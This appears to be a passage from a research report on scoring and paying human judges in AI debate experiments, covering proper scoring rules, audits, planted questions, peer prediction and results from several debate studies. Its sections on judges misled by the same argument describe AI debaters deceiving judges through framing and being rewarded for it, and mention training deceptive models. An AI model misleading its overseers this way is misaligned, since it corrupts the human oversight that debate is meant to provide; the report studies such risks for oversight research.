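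The best rule has a V-shaped curve G, with its lowest point at the prior, the judge's belief before reading. This is because any proper rule's curve can be replaced by two straight lines joining its heights at 0%, the prior and 100%. The original curve is convex, so it can't rise above these lines, and the V pays at least as much on average after any evidence. It pays the same without evidence, because the two curves meet at the prior. The V also stays within the payment limits, since its slopes at the two ends are no steeper than those of the original curve.

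If the prior is p and the maximum payment is $1, the largest possible incentive for effort is the average amount by which the judge's belief after reading exceeds p (counting falls as zero), divided by the larger of p and 1 − p. For a prior of 50%, the best rule is the fixed bonus for naming the right answer. If reading will move the judge's belief to 90% or 10%, the average rise is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and dividing by 0.5 gives an incentive of $0.40. The Brier rule gives $0.16. If the reading takes half an hour and the judge values their time at $15 an hour, the effort costs them $7.50, so the bonus has to be at least $18.75, while the Brier rule needs a maximum payment of about $47.

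The Brier rule does even worse when the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues prove that if the best rule gives an incentive of c, the Brier rule may give as little as c². Evidence that will move a judge from 50% to either 45% or 55% is worth five cents under a $1 bonus, but only a quarter of a cent under the Brier rule.

But the researcher needs to know the judge's prior to use the best rule. Suppose a judge already believes a claim is 80% likely, and reading will move them to 60% or 100%. The fixed bonus gives them no reason to read, because they will give the same answer either way. A V-shaped rule with its corner at 80% gives an incentive of $0.125, and the Brier rule gives $0.04 without using the prior. Li and colleagues show that no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can improve on the Brier rule's worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor, which their proof shows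 is at most 32.

They also consider reports on several questions at once, such as the subclaims of an argument. Suppose close reading has a one-in-ten chance of settling each of ten unrelated subclaims, all of which start at 50%. If the researcher averages ten fixed bonuses with a total maximum of $1, reading is worth five cents. Suppose instead that the judge can choose, after reading, which subclaim will determine a single $1 bonus. The judge then has a 65% chance of being certain about at least one subclaim, and reading is worth about 33 cents.

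This works well when reading the debate informs the judge about all the subclaims. If the judge can investigate each subclaim separately, they have no reason to investigate the rest after settling one. Li and colleagues describe later work by Hartline and colleagues that addresses this problem by requiring the judge to predict several answers correctly. A judge who chooses which subclaim counts also has no financial reason to report the others accurately.

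### Evidence that arrives in small pieces

A debate judge usually decides many times whether to keep reading. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study a similar problem using a biased coin. An expert has to predict the chance that the coin will land heads tomorrow. They can flip it today as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip, and they decide after each flip whether to pay for another. Every strictly proper rule gives the expert an incentive to report their estimate honestly, but some rules lead them to collect more evidence first.

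Neyman and colleagues define an "incentivization index" that ranks proper rules by how precise they make the expert's estimate, and find the unique proper rule that ranks highest. The best rule changes if the researcher cares more about avoiding large errors than small ones. According to Li and colleagues, the analysis applies in the limit where each coin flip takes the expert very little effort.

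If each flip costs c dollars and the Brier rule pays at most M dollars, the expert stops after about √(M·p(1 − p)/c) flips, where p is the current estimate. After n flips, one more flip changes the estimate by an amount with variance of about p(1 − p)/n², which raises the expected payment by M times that variance. The expert stops when this gain falls to c.

If the maximum payment is $1, each flip costs the expert a hundredth of a cent and the estimate is near 50%, the expert flips the coin about 50 times and is typically off by about seven percentage points. Raising the maximum to $16 leads to about 200 flips and a typical error of 3.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many flips, and the number of flips grows only with the square root of the payment, so the payment must be sixteen times as large.

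Other smooth proper rules follow the same pattern, with M replaced by half the curvature of G at the current estimate. A rule therefore gives a stronger incentive for precision at beliefs where G bends more sharply. The V bends only at its corner, so once the estimate is far from the corner, the next flip adds almost nothing to the expected payment. The V is therefore a poor choice for a judge who decides after every speech whether to continue, though it is the best rule for one who decides only once, at the start.

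### Combining the two rules

The V-shaped rule pays the same for every report on one side of the prior, so it gives a judge no reason to state the exact probability. The same is true of the version that Liu and Saona found for risk-averse judges.

Li and colleagues note that adding an arbitrarily small share of a strictly proper rule makes the honest report the single best one and barely reduces the incentive for effort. This solves the mathematical problem, but if the share is very small, a judge who misreports loses almost no expected payment. The table shows the trade-off for a risk-neutral judge who starts at 50%, will move to 90% or 10% after reading, and can earn at most $20.

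| Share of payment under the Brier rule | Value of reading | Cost of reporting 80% instead of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (fixed bonus only) | $8.00 | 0 cents |
| 10% | $7.52 | 2 cents |
| 25% | $6.80 | 5 cents |
| 50% | $5.60 | 10 cents |
| 100% (Brier only) | $3.20 | 20 cents |

An equal mixture of the fixed bonus and the Brier rule keeps 70% of the bonus's incentive to read and half of the Brier rule's penalty for misreporting. It also gives a judge whose belief is far from 50% some reason to continue reading, which the bonus alone may not. If judges are risk-averse, the researcher can binarize the combined score.

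The right share depends on why the judge might misreport. A judge with no reason to lie may only need to be told truthfully that honesty pays best, and even a 10% share makes that true. If the judge gains even 25 cents by misreporting by ten points, no mixture in the table costs them enough to prevent it.

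## How can judges be paid when few of their answers are ever checked?

Every payment rule described so far compares the judge's report with the true answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) points out that most debate experiments have used questions with established answers. A trainer without an answer key can pay for audits of a few claims or compare judges with one another.

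### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a researcher audits each claim with probability a, using a random draw that ignores the judge's report. The judge earns a proper score if the claim is audited and a flat fee otherwise. Their expected payment is a × (expected score) + (1 − a) × (fee). The report affects only the expected score, so honesty is still the best choice. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking whether ten published studies would replicate. If each study has some chance of being repeated, judges have a reason to report honestly on all ten.

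Random selection also reduces the number of audits needed when an argument has many subclaims. If a researcher pays for only one randomly chosen report out of ten to stop judges from hedging across them, the researcher needs to find the true answer only for that one.

Rare audits weaken the incentive for honesty and effort unless the payment grows. With an $8 prize and a 5% chance of an audit, a ten-point misreport costs the judge an average of 0.4 cents instead of eight, and the prize must rise to $160 to restore the eight-cent penalty. Similarly, a judge who needed a maximum Brier payment of about $47 to make half an hour's reading worthwhile when every debate was audited needs about $470 when the researcher audits one in ten. The average amount paid stays the same because the researcher pays a tenth as often.

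In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyse this arrangement for students who grade each other's work. Teaching assistants mark a random sample, and students earn a flat reward for the rest. They had earlier run such a system in a large class for three years, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that it worked well.

The chance of a successful audit must not depend on the true answer either. Suppose an expert checks a disputed proof. Finding an error settles the matter, but failing to find one may not. If audits settle 60% of false claims and only 30% of true ones, the judge does best to report half the odds they believe, so a judge who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true would report 33%. Lehmann describes an extreme case, in which an employee predicts whether their firm will go bankrupt and the firm pays only if it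 survives. The employee does best to report a zero probability of bankruptcy, whatever they believe.

### Audits that depend on the report

A researcher may want to audit some reports more often than others. Carro and colleagues found that judges' highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than their other verdicts, which suggests auditing the less confident ones more often. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that basing checks on what graders report might catch lazy graders more efficiently. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) takes up this idea.

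Suppose the researcher audits half of all reports from 40% to 60% and only 5% of the others, and pays nothing without an audit. A judge who is 90% sure then has a strong reason to report 60%, because that makes payment ten times as likely. A generous flat fee for unaudited reports instead gives judges a reason to avoid audits. If the fee is $1, the most the Brier rule can pay, a judge who believes 55% gains by reporting 61%, which cuts the chance of an audit from 50% to 5%.

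The researcher can remove both distortions by dividing the score by the chance of an audit. Let a(r) be that chance for a report r. The judge receives S(r, 1)/a(r) if an audit finds the claim true, S(r, 0)/a(r) if it finds the claim false, and nothing without an audit. The expected payment is

a(r) × [p·S(r, 1)/a(r) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)/a(r)] + [1 − a(r)] × 0

= p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

The audit chance, a(r), cancels, so the expected score is the same as if every claim were audited. The proof requires a(r) to be above zero for every report r and the judge to be risk-neutral. The researcher can add the same fixed sum in every case without changing the judge's incentives.

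For the judge who believes 90%, the payments are as follows.

| | Report 90% (honest) | Report 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit | 5% | 50% |
| Ordinary Brier payment if true, if false | $0.99, $0.19 | $0.84, $0.64 |
| Expected ordinary payment | $0.05 | $0.41 |
| Weighted payment if true, if false | $19.80, $3.80 | $1.68, $1.28 |
| Expected weighted payment | $0.91 | $0.82 |

The weighted payments can be very large. A rule that pays at most $1 when every answer is audited pays up to $20 when the chance of an audit is 5%, and up to $1,000 when it is 0.1%. A risk-averse judge dislikes such rare, large payments. With square-root utility, the judge in the table would much rather report 60%, which gives an even chance of $1.28 or $1.68, than report 90% and get nothing 95% of the time.

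Paying in chances of a prize solves this too. If the lowest audit chance is 5%, an audited judge wins a $20 prize with probability S × 0.05/a(r). The audit chance a(r) cancels out, so the overall chance of winning is 5% of the expected score for any report. The judge in the table has a 4.55% chance of winning by reporting 90% and a 4.1% chance by reporting 60%. Auditing unsure reports more often gives the trainer more true answers, but it gives judges no more incentive than auditing every report with a 5% chance would.

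### Planted questions

A researcher can mix in claims whose answers they already know instead of auditing real ones. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes schemes that score people on these "gold standard" questions, which make up a small fraction of the total. Each planted question takes some of the judge's time but requires no expert time. If judges can't tell which questions are planted, they have the same incentives as under a random audit.

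If judges can tell which claims are planted, the scheme stops working on the questions that matter. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are planted and a judge recognises 5 of them. Only 5 of the other 95 will count towards the judge's pay, so the incentive to be careful on those 95 falls by almost half. A judge who recognises all 10 can read those closely and guess at the rest. The researcher would then see an excellent record and no sign of the guessing.

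Judges can also distort their reports without knowing which claims were planted. Inserting an error into a correct argument is easier than finding a claim that is surprising but certainly true, so the planted claims may be mostly false. If false claims are four times as likely as true ones to be planted, a judge who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true earns the most on average by reporting 20%, because the report affects the judge's pay only if the claim was planted. To avoid this, the researcher needs planted claims that resemble the real ones in difficulty, style and the share that are true.

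Auditing real claims after judges have reported avoids these problems, because there are no planted questions to recognise. Combining planted questions with a few such audits would also let the researcher check whether judges do equally well on planted questions and real claims.

### Reports that choose what to examine next

In debate, a judge's reports may determine which subclaim is examined next. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debate as repeatedly reducing a difficult question to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve. Suppose an argument rests on subclaims A and B, which the judge believes are 60% and 90% likely to be true. The researcher has an expert examine whichever subclaim the judge reports as less likely, and pays the judge based on the Brier score for that subclaim alone.

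If the judge reports honestly, the expert examines A and the judge expects $0.76. If the judge instead reports 95% for A and 90% for B, the expert examines B and the judge expects $0.91. Hiding the doubt the researcher most needed to know about therefore raises the judge's expected payment by 15 cents. The judge isn't penalized for the false report on A because nobody scores it.

Economists have studied this problem as a choice between actions, where an expert predicts the result of each action and the decision maker takes only one. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike, as the Brier rule does) gives the expert the right incentives. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), this holds even if honesty about the actions not taken only has to score as well as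 lying.

Choosing at random restores the incentive to report honestly. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a market used to make a decision can be strictly proper only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. The payment then has to be weighted, as with audits. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) does this by dividing the score by the probability of the option taken.

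In the example, the researcher could examine the more doubtful subclaim with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. The expected payment is

0.9 × (score on A)/0.9 + 0.1 × (score on B)/0.1 = (score on A) + (score on B).

The judge can no longer gain by influencing where the expert looks. An honest judge expects to earn $1.67, and reporting 95% for A costs the judge 12 cents on average no matter where the expert is more likely to look. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) gives the general version, in which the forecaster expects the same payoff as if every option had its own properly scored market.

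A decision maker who chooses at random will sometimes take an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that making this unlikely leads to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. It proposes having people forecast a proxy for the outcome instead, so that the decision need not be random. But a debate trainer has less to lose from random choice than a company choosing an investment, because at worst an expert spends an afternoon checking a subclaim that was probably fine.

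With several judges, the researcher may not need random choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* scores two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. A forecaster then gains no advantage by moving the examination to an easier question, because it is easier for the rival too. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* has people report at the same time. Since no one knows what the others will say, no one can be sure which option their own report will bring about, and under certain conditions this uncertainty makes a random draw unnecessary.

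A researcher who wants to know only which subclaim is most doubtful can use an asymmetric rule. Let f be the reported probability that the examined subclaim is false. The judge gets 0.5 + f − f²/2 if the expert finds it false and 0.5 − f²/2 if the expert finds it true. A judge who believes it is false with probability q does best by reporting f = q, and then expects to get 0.5 + q²/2. This amount rises with q, so the judge wants the expert to examine the subclaim the judge doubts more. Here the judge expects $0.58 if the expert examines A and about $0.51 if the expert examines B.

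Oesterheld and Conitzer's decision scoring rules are a general form of this idea. The expert recommends one action and predicts only what will follow from it, and the payment works like a share in the result. Unlike weighted random choice, this needs no wasted examinations or rare, large payments, but it reveals much less about the expert's beliefs. In the example, any report that makes B look less doubtful than A earns the same payment. The judge also gains an outside stake in finding errors, which could distort their reports on the debate as a whole.

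### Reports that change the answer

Sometimes a report affects the outcome used to score it. In debate, the most likely case is an auditor who sees the judge's report and partly defers to it. Suppose that for every ten percentage points by which the report exceeds 50%, the auditor becomes one percentage point more likely to declare the claim true. Under the Brier rule, a judge who believes 80% does best by reporting 87.5%, because exaggerating makes the auditor more likely to agree with the report.

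Della Penna (2026) states in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that a report may be evidence for a decision but "must not write its own answer key". He defines ε as the most that a report can change the probabilities of the verdicts used to score it. If the verdict can change the payment by at most L, this influence reduces the advantage of honest reporting by up to 2Lε. Under a Brier rule that pays up to $1, misreporting by ten percentage points costs only one cent, so an ε of half a percentage point could cancel that cost. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises the reward for influencing the auditor in the same proportion. The simplest protection is to keep the report from the auditor.

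Larger payments can help with a different problem, when the judge has a stake in what the trainer decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies scoring rules for experts with such a stake. Della Penna shows that if the stake is worth at most a known sum to the judge, a large enough advantage for honest reports can outweigh it.

### Scoring against an imperfect answer

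Auditors who never see the reports can still make mistakes. Suppose an auditor gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A judge who is 90% sure that a claim is true expects the auditor to confirm it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so the judge should report 74% under the ordinary Brier rule. Such errors pull reports towards 50% even if judges are risk neutral.

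Surrogate scoring corrects for the noise. Let e₁ be the chance that the auditor calls a true claim false and e₀ the chance that the auditor calls a false claim true. The judge's score is

[(1 − e₀)·S(r, 1) − e₁·S(r, 0)]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the verdict is "true", and

[(1 − e₁)·S(r, 0) − e₀·S(r, 1)]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the verdict is "false".

This payment equals, on average over the auditor's errors, what the judge would earn if scored against the truth. With both error rates at 20%, a report of 90% earns about $1.26 if the auditor confirms the claim and −$0.08 if not. For a true claim, the average is 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.077, or $0.99, which is what the Brier rule pays. A judge who believes 90% therefore still does best by reporting 90%, though the researcher may have to add a fixed sum to avoid negative payments.

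*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) applies the method to noisy versions of the truth and to other people's unverified reports. *Replication Markets* (2020) notes the difficulty of finding a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known. A trainer could estimate an auditor's error rates from questions with known answers. The auditor's errors must also be independent of what the judge knows. If the arguments that mislead judges also mislead the auditor, a judge can predict the auditor's mistakes, and the correction fails.

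### Paying judges for predicting one another

If no answers can be checked, the researcher can only score each judge against other judges' reports. Paying people to give the same answer as someone else is easy to explain but tends to suppress unusual knowledge. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph has an incentive to label it just "lynx", because few others will know more than that.

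Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores the prediction that a person's answer implies about other people's answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes the version for two possible answers. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a judge who reads carefully finds 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones convincing. Each judge reports "convincing" or "unconvincing".

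1. The researcher works out what each answer implies about another judge. If one judge finds a claim convincing, another will too with probability (0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.2²)/0.45 = 59%. If the first finds it unconvincing, the probability is 34%.
2. The researcher treats a report of "convincing" as a 59% forecast that a second, randomly chosen judge will report "convincing", and treats "unconvincing" as a 34% forecast.
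3. The first judge receives the Brier score for that forecast, with the second judge's report as the outcome.

| | Second judge reports "convincing" | Second judge reports "unconvincing" |
|---|---|---|
| Report "convincing" | $0.83 | $0.65 |
| Report "unconvincing" | $0.56 | $0.89 |

A judge who finds the claim convincing expects to earn $0.76 by saying so and $0.69 by saying the opposite. A judge who finds it unconvincing expects to earn $0.78 by saying so and $0.71 by saying the opposite. Each judge does best by being honest if the others are, so honesty is an equilibrium. The trainer can then convert each answer into a probability that the claim is true, 78% for "convincing" and 27% for "unconvincing".

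The mechanism depends on strong assumptions. All judges must start with the same beliefs, the researcher must know those beliefs and how reliable the judges are, and each judge's impression must be independent of the others' once we know whether the claim is true. Judges must also be risk neutral. Zhang, Pennock and Xu note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that converting the scores into lotteries removes this last assumption but often makes the scores less sensitive to the quality of a judge's work.

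Honesty is also neither the only equilibrium nor the best paid. Judges average $0.77 each when everyone is honest, but each gets $0.89 if everyone reports "unconvincing" without reading anything, and $0.83 if everyone reports "convincing". Kong and colleagues show how to choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in this two-answer setting. Their result assumes that judges have only their honest impressions to coordinate on.

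### How people respond to peer prediction

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction in 2014 with about 2,000 people online. Players in groups of three or four pretended to be children who had each received a candy from the same house. M&M's made up 20% of the candies at one type of house and 70% at the other, the same odds as in the debate example. In each of 20 or 30 rounds, players told a clown which candy they had received, and their pay depended on what the others in their group said. The researchers tried four sets of payments.

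| Payments | Average pay if everyone is honest | Pay if everyone gives the same answer | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared answer pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 5% or fewer |
| Both shared answers pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% |
| Players gain by breaking from a shared answer | $0.90 | $0.80 | None |
| Shared answers pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | None |

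Under the first set of payments, 46% of games ended with everyone claiming to have M&M's. Under the second, 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The other two sets stopped players from settling on one answer but didn't make them honest. Under the third, more than half the players answered almost at random. A comparison group played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of its members were honest in every round.

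The experiment's design favoured flat pay in some ways. Reporting a candy takes no effort, whereas a judge has to read a debate. The players met the same people round after round, and, as Kong and colleagues point out, nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium. But debate judges who work together for months would have even more chances to find a profitable shared answer.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In the online opinion polls run for *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014), peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee on "peer betting", in which people could do unpaid tasks to learn more before answering. Those paid by comparison with others did more of these tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those paid according to the truth. In AI training, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*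 (2026) used peer-prediction scores to choose between language models' answers, and training on those choices made deceptive models more accurate. This work did not test human judges who can talk to one another.

### Truth serums and self-resolving markets

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works without the researcher knowing what judges initially believe. Each judge gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so judges score higher when their answer is more common than people predicted. Judges also earn a score for the accuracy of their predictions. The reasoning is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so each judge should expect others to underestimate how common their own honest answer is.

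The original version needs a large group, accepts only fixed categories of answer, and has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty. Lehmann also finds that most experiments haven't tested the payments. Researchers usually tell participants that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain why. This is effective. In one study, people who only imagined donating their earnings said they would give 77%, while those given the assurance said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real. But the assurance is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold, so a researcher can't give it as safely as under a proper scoring rule.

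*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which judges report in turn and each sees the earlier reports. The market ends with some probability after every report and pays all but a few judges according to the final prediction. If that prediction is R, a judge who reported r gets R ln r + (1 − R) ln(1 − r), the logarithmic score with R in place of the truth. A judge who believes 70% should expect the final judge, if honest and better informed, to report 70% on average, even though new evidence may move that report either way, so 70% is the best report.

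The evidence for such markets is mixed. Lehmann reports one experiment in which they predicted the contents of an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did, but few participants passed the comprehension check and many may not have noticed the difference between the two. Della Penna notes that, in theory, as more people with overlapping information join, each person's knowledge matters less to the final prediction and the reward for reporting it honestly shrinks towards zero.

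Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms that don't require knowing the true answer and doesn't yet recommend using them in practice. One of the better-supported ideas is to pay people for predicting what a panel of proven forecasters would say. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment schemes, and the group paid this way was more accurate than participants whose pay didn't depend on their answers and about as accurate as those paid according to the actual outcomes. The method's success may have depended on participants trusting the panel to be close to the truth.

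### Judges misled by the same argument

A persuasive argument for a false conclusion is a hard test for all these methods, because every judge reads it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that a debater can mislead people by how it frames truthful evidence, without making any false statements.

Suppose one judge spots the flaw in such an argument but expects 80% of the others to find it convincing. Under the peer-prediction payments above, reporting "unconvincing" earns 0.8 × $0.56 + 0.2 × $0.89 = $0.63 on average, while reporting "convincing" earns $0.80. The judge therefore loses 17 cents by reporting honestly, and earns more by reporting "convincing" whenever they expect more than about 46% of the others to do so. If judges know this, even a large minority who spot the flaw may report "convincing". The debater is then rewarded for the flawed argument and learns to argue the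 same way again.

The Bayesian truth serum can protect the minority, but only if the persuaded judges expect little dissent. Suppose 20% of judges answer "false" and predict that 20% will, while the other 80% answer "true" and predict that only 5% will disagree. The geometric mean of the predicted shares for "false", which the serum uses, is then about 6.6%, so "false" earns ln(0.20/0.066) = 1.11, while "true" earns −0.14. If the persuaded judges instead predict that 25% will disagree, "false" earns −0.18 and "true" earns 0.05, even though the correct answer is the same.

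Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a mechanism can't avoid this weakness if it uses only people's reports and has no advance information about what honest reports should look like. In their model, people can learn something useful with effort, or notice something irrelevant without effort, such as the length of an essay. If everyone notices the same irrelevant thing, they can coordinate on it, and the mechanism can't distinguish the two kinds of information. For any such mechanism, there are situations in which everyone is better off reporting what they noticed without effort. In debate, judges could coordinate in this way on which side sounds more confident.

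Audits don't have this flaw, because a judge who saw through the argument expects a better score for saying so. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that adding peer prediction for unaudited claims increases the number of audits needed, for every applicable mechanism they knew of. Suppose close reading takes effort worth 20 cents to a judge and raises their expected payment on an audited claim by $2. With a flat fee for unaudited claims, a 10% chance of an audit is enough to make reading worthwhile. If unaudited claims instead pay by peer prediction, and everyone else repeats the persuasive argument, an honest judge earns 17 cents less on each unaudited claim than one who repeats it too. The researcher then has to audit about 17% of claims to make reading worthwhile.

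An argument that fools everyone produces confident reports that agree with one another, so a trainer who audits only disputed or uncertain claims will never discover the problem. Weighted payments let the trainer audit confident, unanimous verdicts less often than others, but the chance of an audit has to stay high enough to catch such an argument before the debaters learn to rely on it.

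## How have debate experiments rewarded their judges, and what do debate protocols need from them?

In 2023, Michael and colleagues scored debate judges by the logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper, and ranked them by average score, but paid everyone by the hour regardless of score. Later debate experiments have asked judges for their confidence in other ways, some of which are hard to score.

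### A score without money

Nineteen people at New York University took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team and one was a master's student. They debated questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one, and both could quote short passages.

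After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either asked for another round or ended the debate. The judge's score was

log₂(final probability for the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued).

A judge who continued twice and finished at 90% scored −0.25 if the favoured answer was correct and −3.42 if it wasn't. The screen showed the judge both possible scores for the probabilities they had entered.

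The penalty for continuing the debate doesn't affect which final report is best, because it is the same whatever the judge reports. Michael and colleagues add that judges also have no reason to misreport to the debaters during the debate, but this doesn't follow from their proof, because only the final probabilities were scored and the debaters could see the earlier ones. A judge who was 90% sure of answer A could report 60% partway through to make A's debater produce more evidence, without lowering their own score.

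The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct. They tested both methods with human experts and with GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time.

| Setting | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
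| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The researchers measured calibration error by sorting judges' final probabilities into ten-point bands and comparing the probabilities in each band with how often the judges were right. In human debates, the average gap was 11 percentage points. Even perfectly calibrated judges would show some gap in a sample of 154, because each band contains few debates. Across all rounds of the human debates, judges tended to be underconfident when they reported less than 90% and overconfident when they reported more. When their final report was 95% or higher, they were right 88% of the time.

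Some of that overconfidence may come from the answer key. Judges were predicting which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. The researchers estimated from debaters' feedback that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, so a judge who understood a story perfectly could still lose heavily by reporting 99%.

The scores are surprisingly poor given how often the judges were right. A judge who immediately reported 50% without reading anything would have scored −1, which beats the average in every setting except human debate. The penalties for extra rounds explain only part of this. In AI debates, judges averaged about −1 even before the penalties, because their confident mistakes cancelled out what they gained by being right more often than chance. If they had reported 78% for their favoured answer every time, they would have averaged −0.76.

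### What the leaderboard can and cannot explain

Judges in all four settings had the same incentives, so the scoring rule can't explain why they were more accurate in human debates than in human consultancies. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), although the participants varied somewhat between settings and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project.

The experiment can't show whether the scoring rule made anyone more honest or more accurate, because no group judged debates for hourly pay alone, for pay based on the same rule, or without seeing the possible scores. The judges also learned the correct answer after each debate and discussed mistakes in regular feedback sessions, which could have improved their calibration even without a leaderboard.

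The pattern of errors also has several possible explanations. Underconfidence below 90% could be sincere, or judges could have shaded their reports after seeing how much they would lose for a wrong answer, as participants did when Danz and colleagues showed them the payments. Overconfidence above 90% could also be sincere, or judges could have been trying to top a ranking, which rewards exaggeration.

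Exaggerating lowered a judge's expected score substantially. A judge who is right 88% of the time averages −0.53 by reporting 88% and −0.81 by reporting 99%. The difference is more than the penalty for five extra rounds. Judges remained overconfident anyway, which suggests that many of them believed their high probabilities.

### The charge for another round

Michael and colleagues penalized extra rounds because a long enough debate could have revealed the whole story, and the judge would then have known as much as the debaters. They wanted to know how well debate works when the judge's time is limited.

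The 0.05 penalty for another round is based on the example of a judge who is 90% sure. Becoming 92% sure would raise the judge's expected score by about 0.07, which is more than the penalty. But judges can't count on becoming more confident, so the value of another round depends on how far it might move their belief in either direction.

Suppose another round will move the judge from 90% to either 95% or 85%, with equal probability. Under the logarithmic rule, that round is worth 0.02, so the judge should stop. If the round will move them to 98% or 82%, it is worth 0.06, and the judge should continue. At 50%, the round has to move the belief by about 13 points in either direction to be worth the 0.05 charge. The charge therefore discourages judges from reading further when they expect to learn little, even if a small change in their report would be useful to the trainer.

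In practice, judges often stopped too soon. They ended a quarter of the human debates they got wrong after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening argument. They ended another 8% immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges found another round tiring, which the 0.05 penalty didn't account for. Judges stopped early even though they were paid by the hour and could earn more by continuing.

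The researchers propose making judges wait for at least one more round in these cases, or strengthening the incentive to be right. Requiring another round is more direct because it doesn't depend on the judge knowing how much they might learn from it. Later experiments avoided the problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance, so a charge couldn't influence when judges stopped.

### How later experiments asked for confidence

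*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of reading questions, with AI models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy. They gave each answer as a confidence between 5% and 95%, a limit that would keep a logarithmic score finite. In debates where judges only read the transcript, excluding judgments below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

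These judges were underconfident, partly because the limit meant that a judge who was 99% sure could report only 95%. They also received no feedback after their initial training. But they saw different debaters and worked under different rules from the 2023 judges, so the contrast can't be attributed to either the feedback or the leaderboard.

Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers. They deliberately didn't use the correct answers to select judges, because future overseers may not have them. A judge who knows about this selection method and wants to keep the job has a reason to give the answer that others are likely to give, which is also the basic weakness of paying people for agreement.

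Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The researchers paid about $16 an hour for the screening survey and report no bonus for accurate judgments.

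After all 68 judges had judged consultancies, the researchers chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection could account for some of debate's advantage, although judgments made before reading any arguments were about equally accurate for debates and consultancies.

Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate, consultancy or group discussion. Participants chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Because each participant made only one judgment, a leaderboard would have ranked them mostly by luck.

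| Study | What judges stated | Who set the length | Confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A probability for each answer | The judge | Too low below 90%, too high above |
| Khan and colleagues | A confidence from 5% to 95% | The researchers | Too low |
| Rahman and colleagues | True or false, and a rating from 0 to 100 | The researchers | Too high, especially above 80 |
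| Carro and colleagues | One of two statements, and a rating from 0 to 100 | The researchers | Ratings of 85 or more were right 75% of the time |

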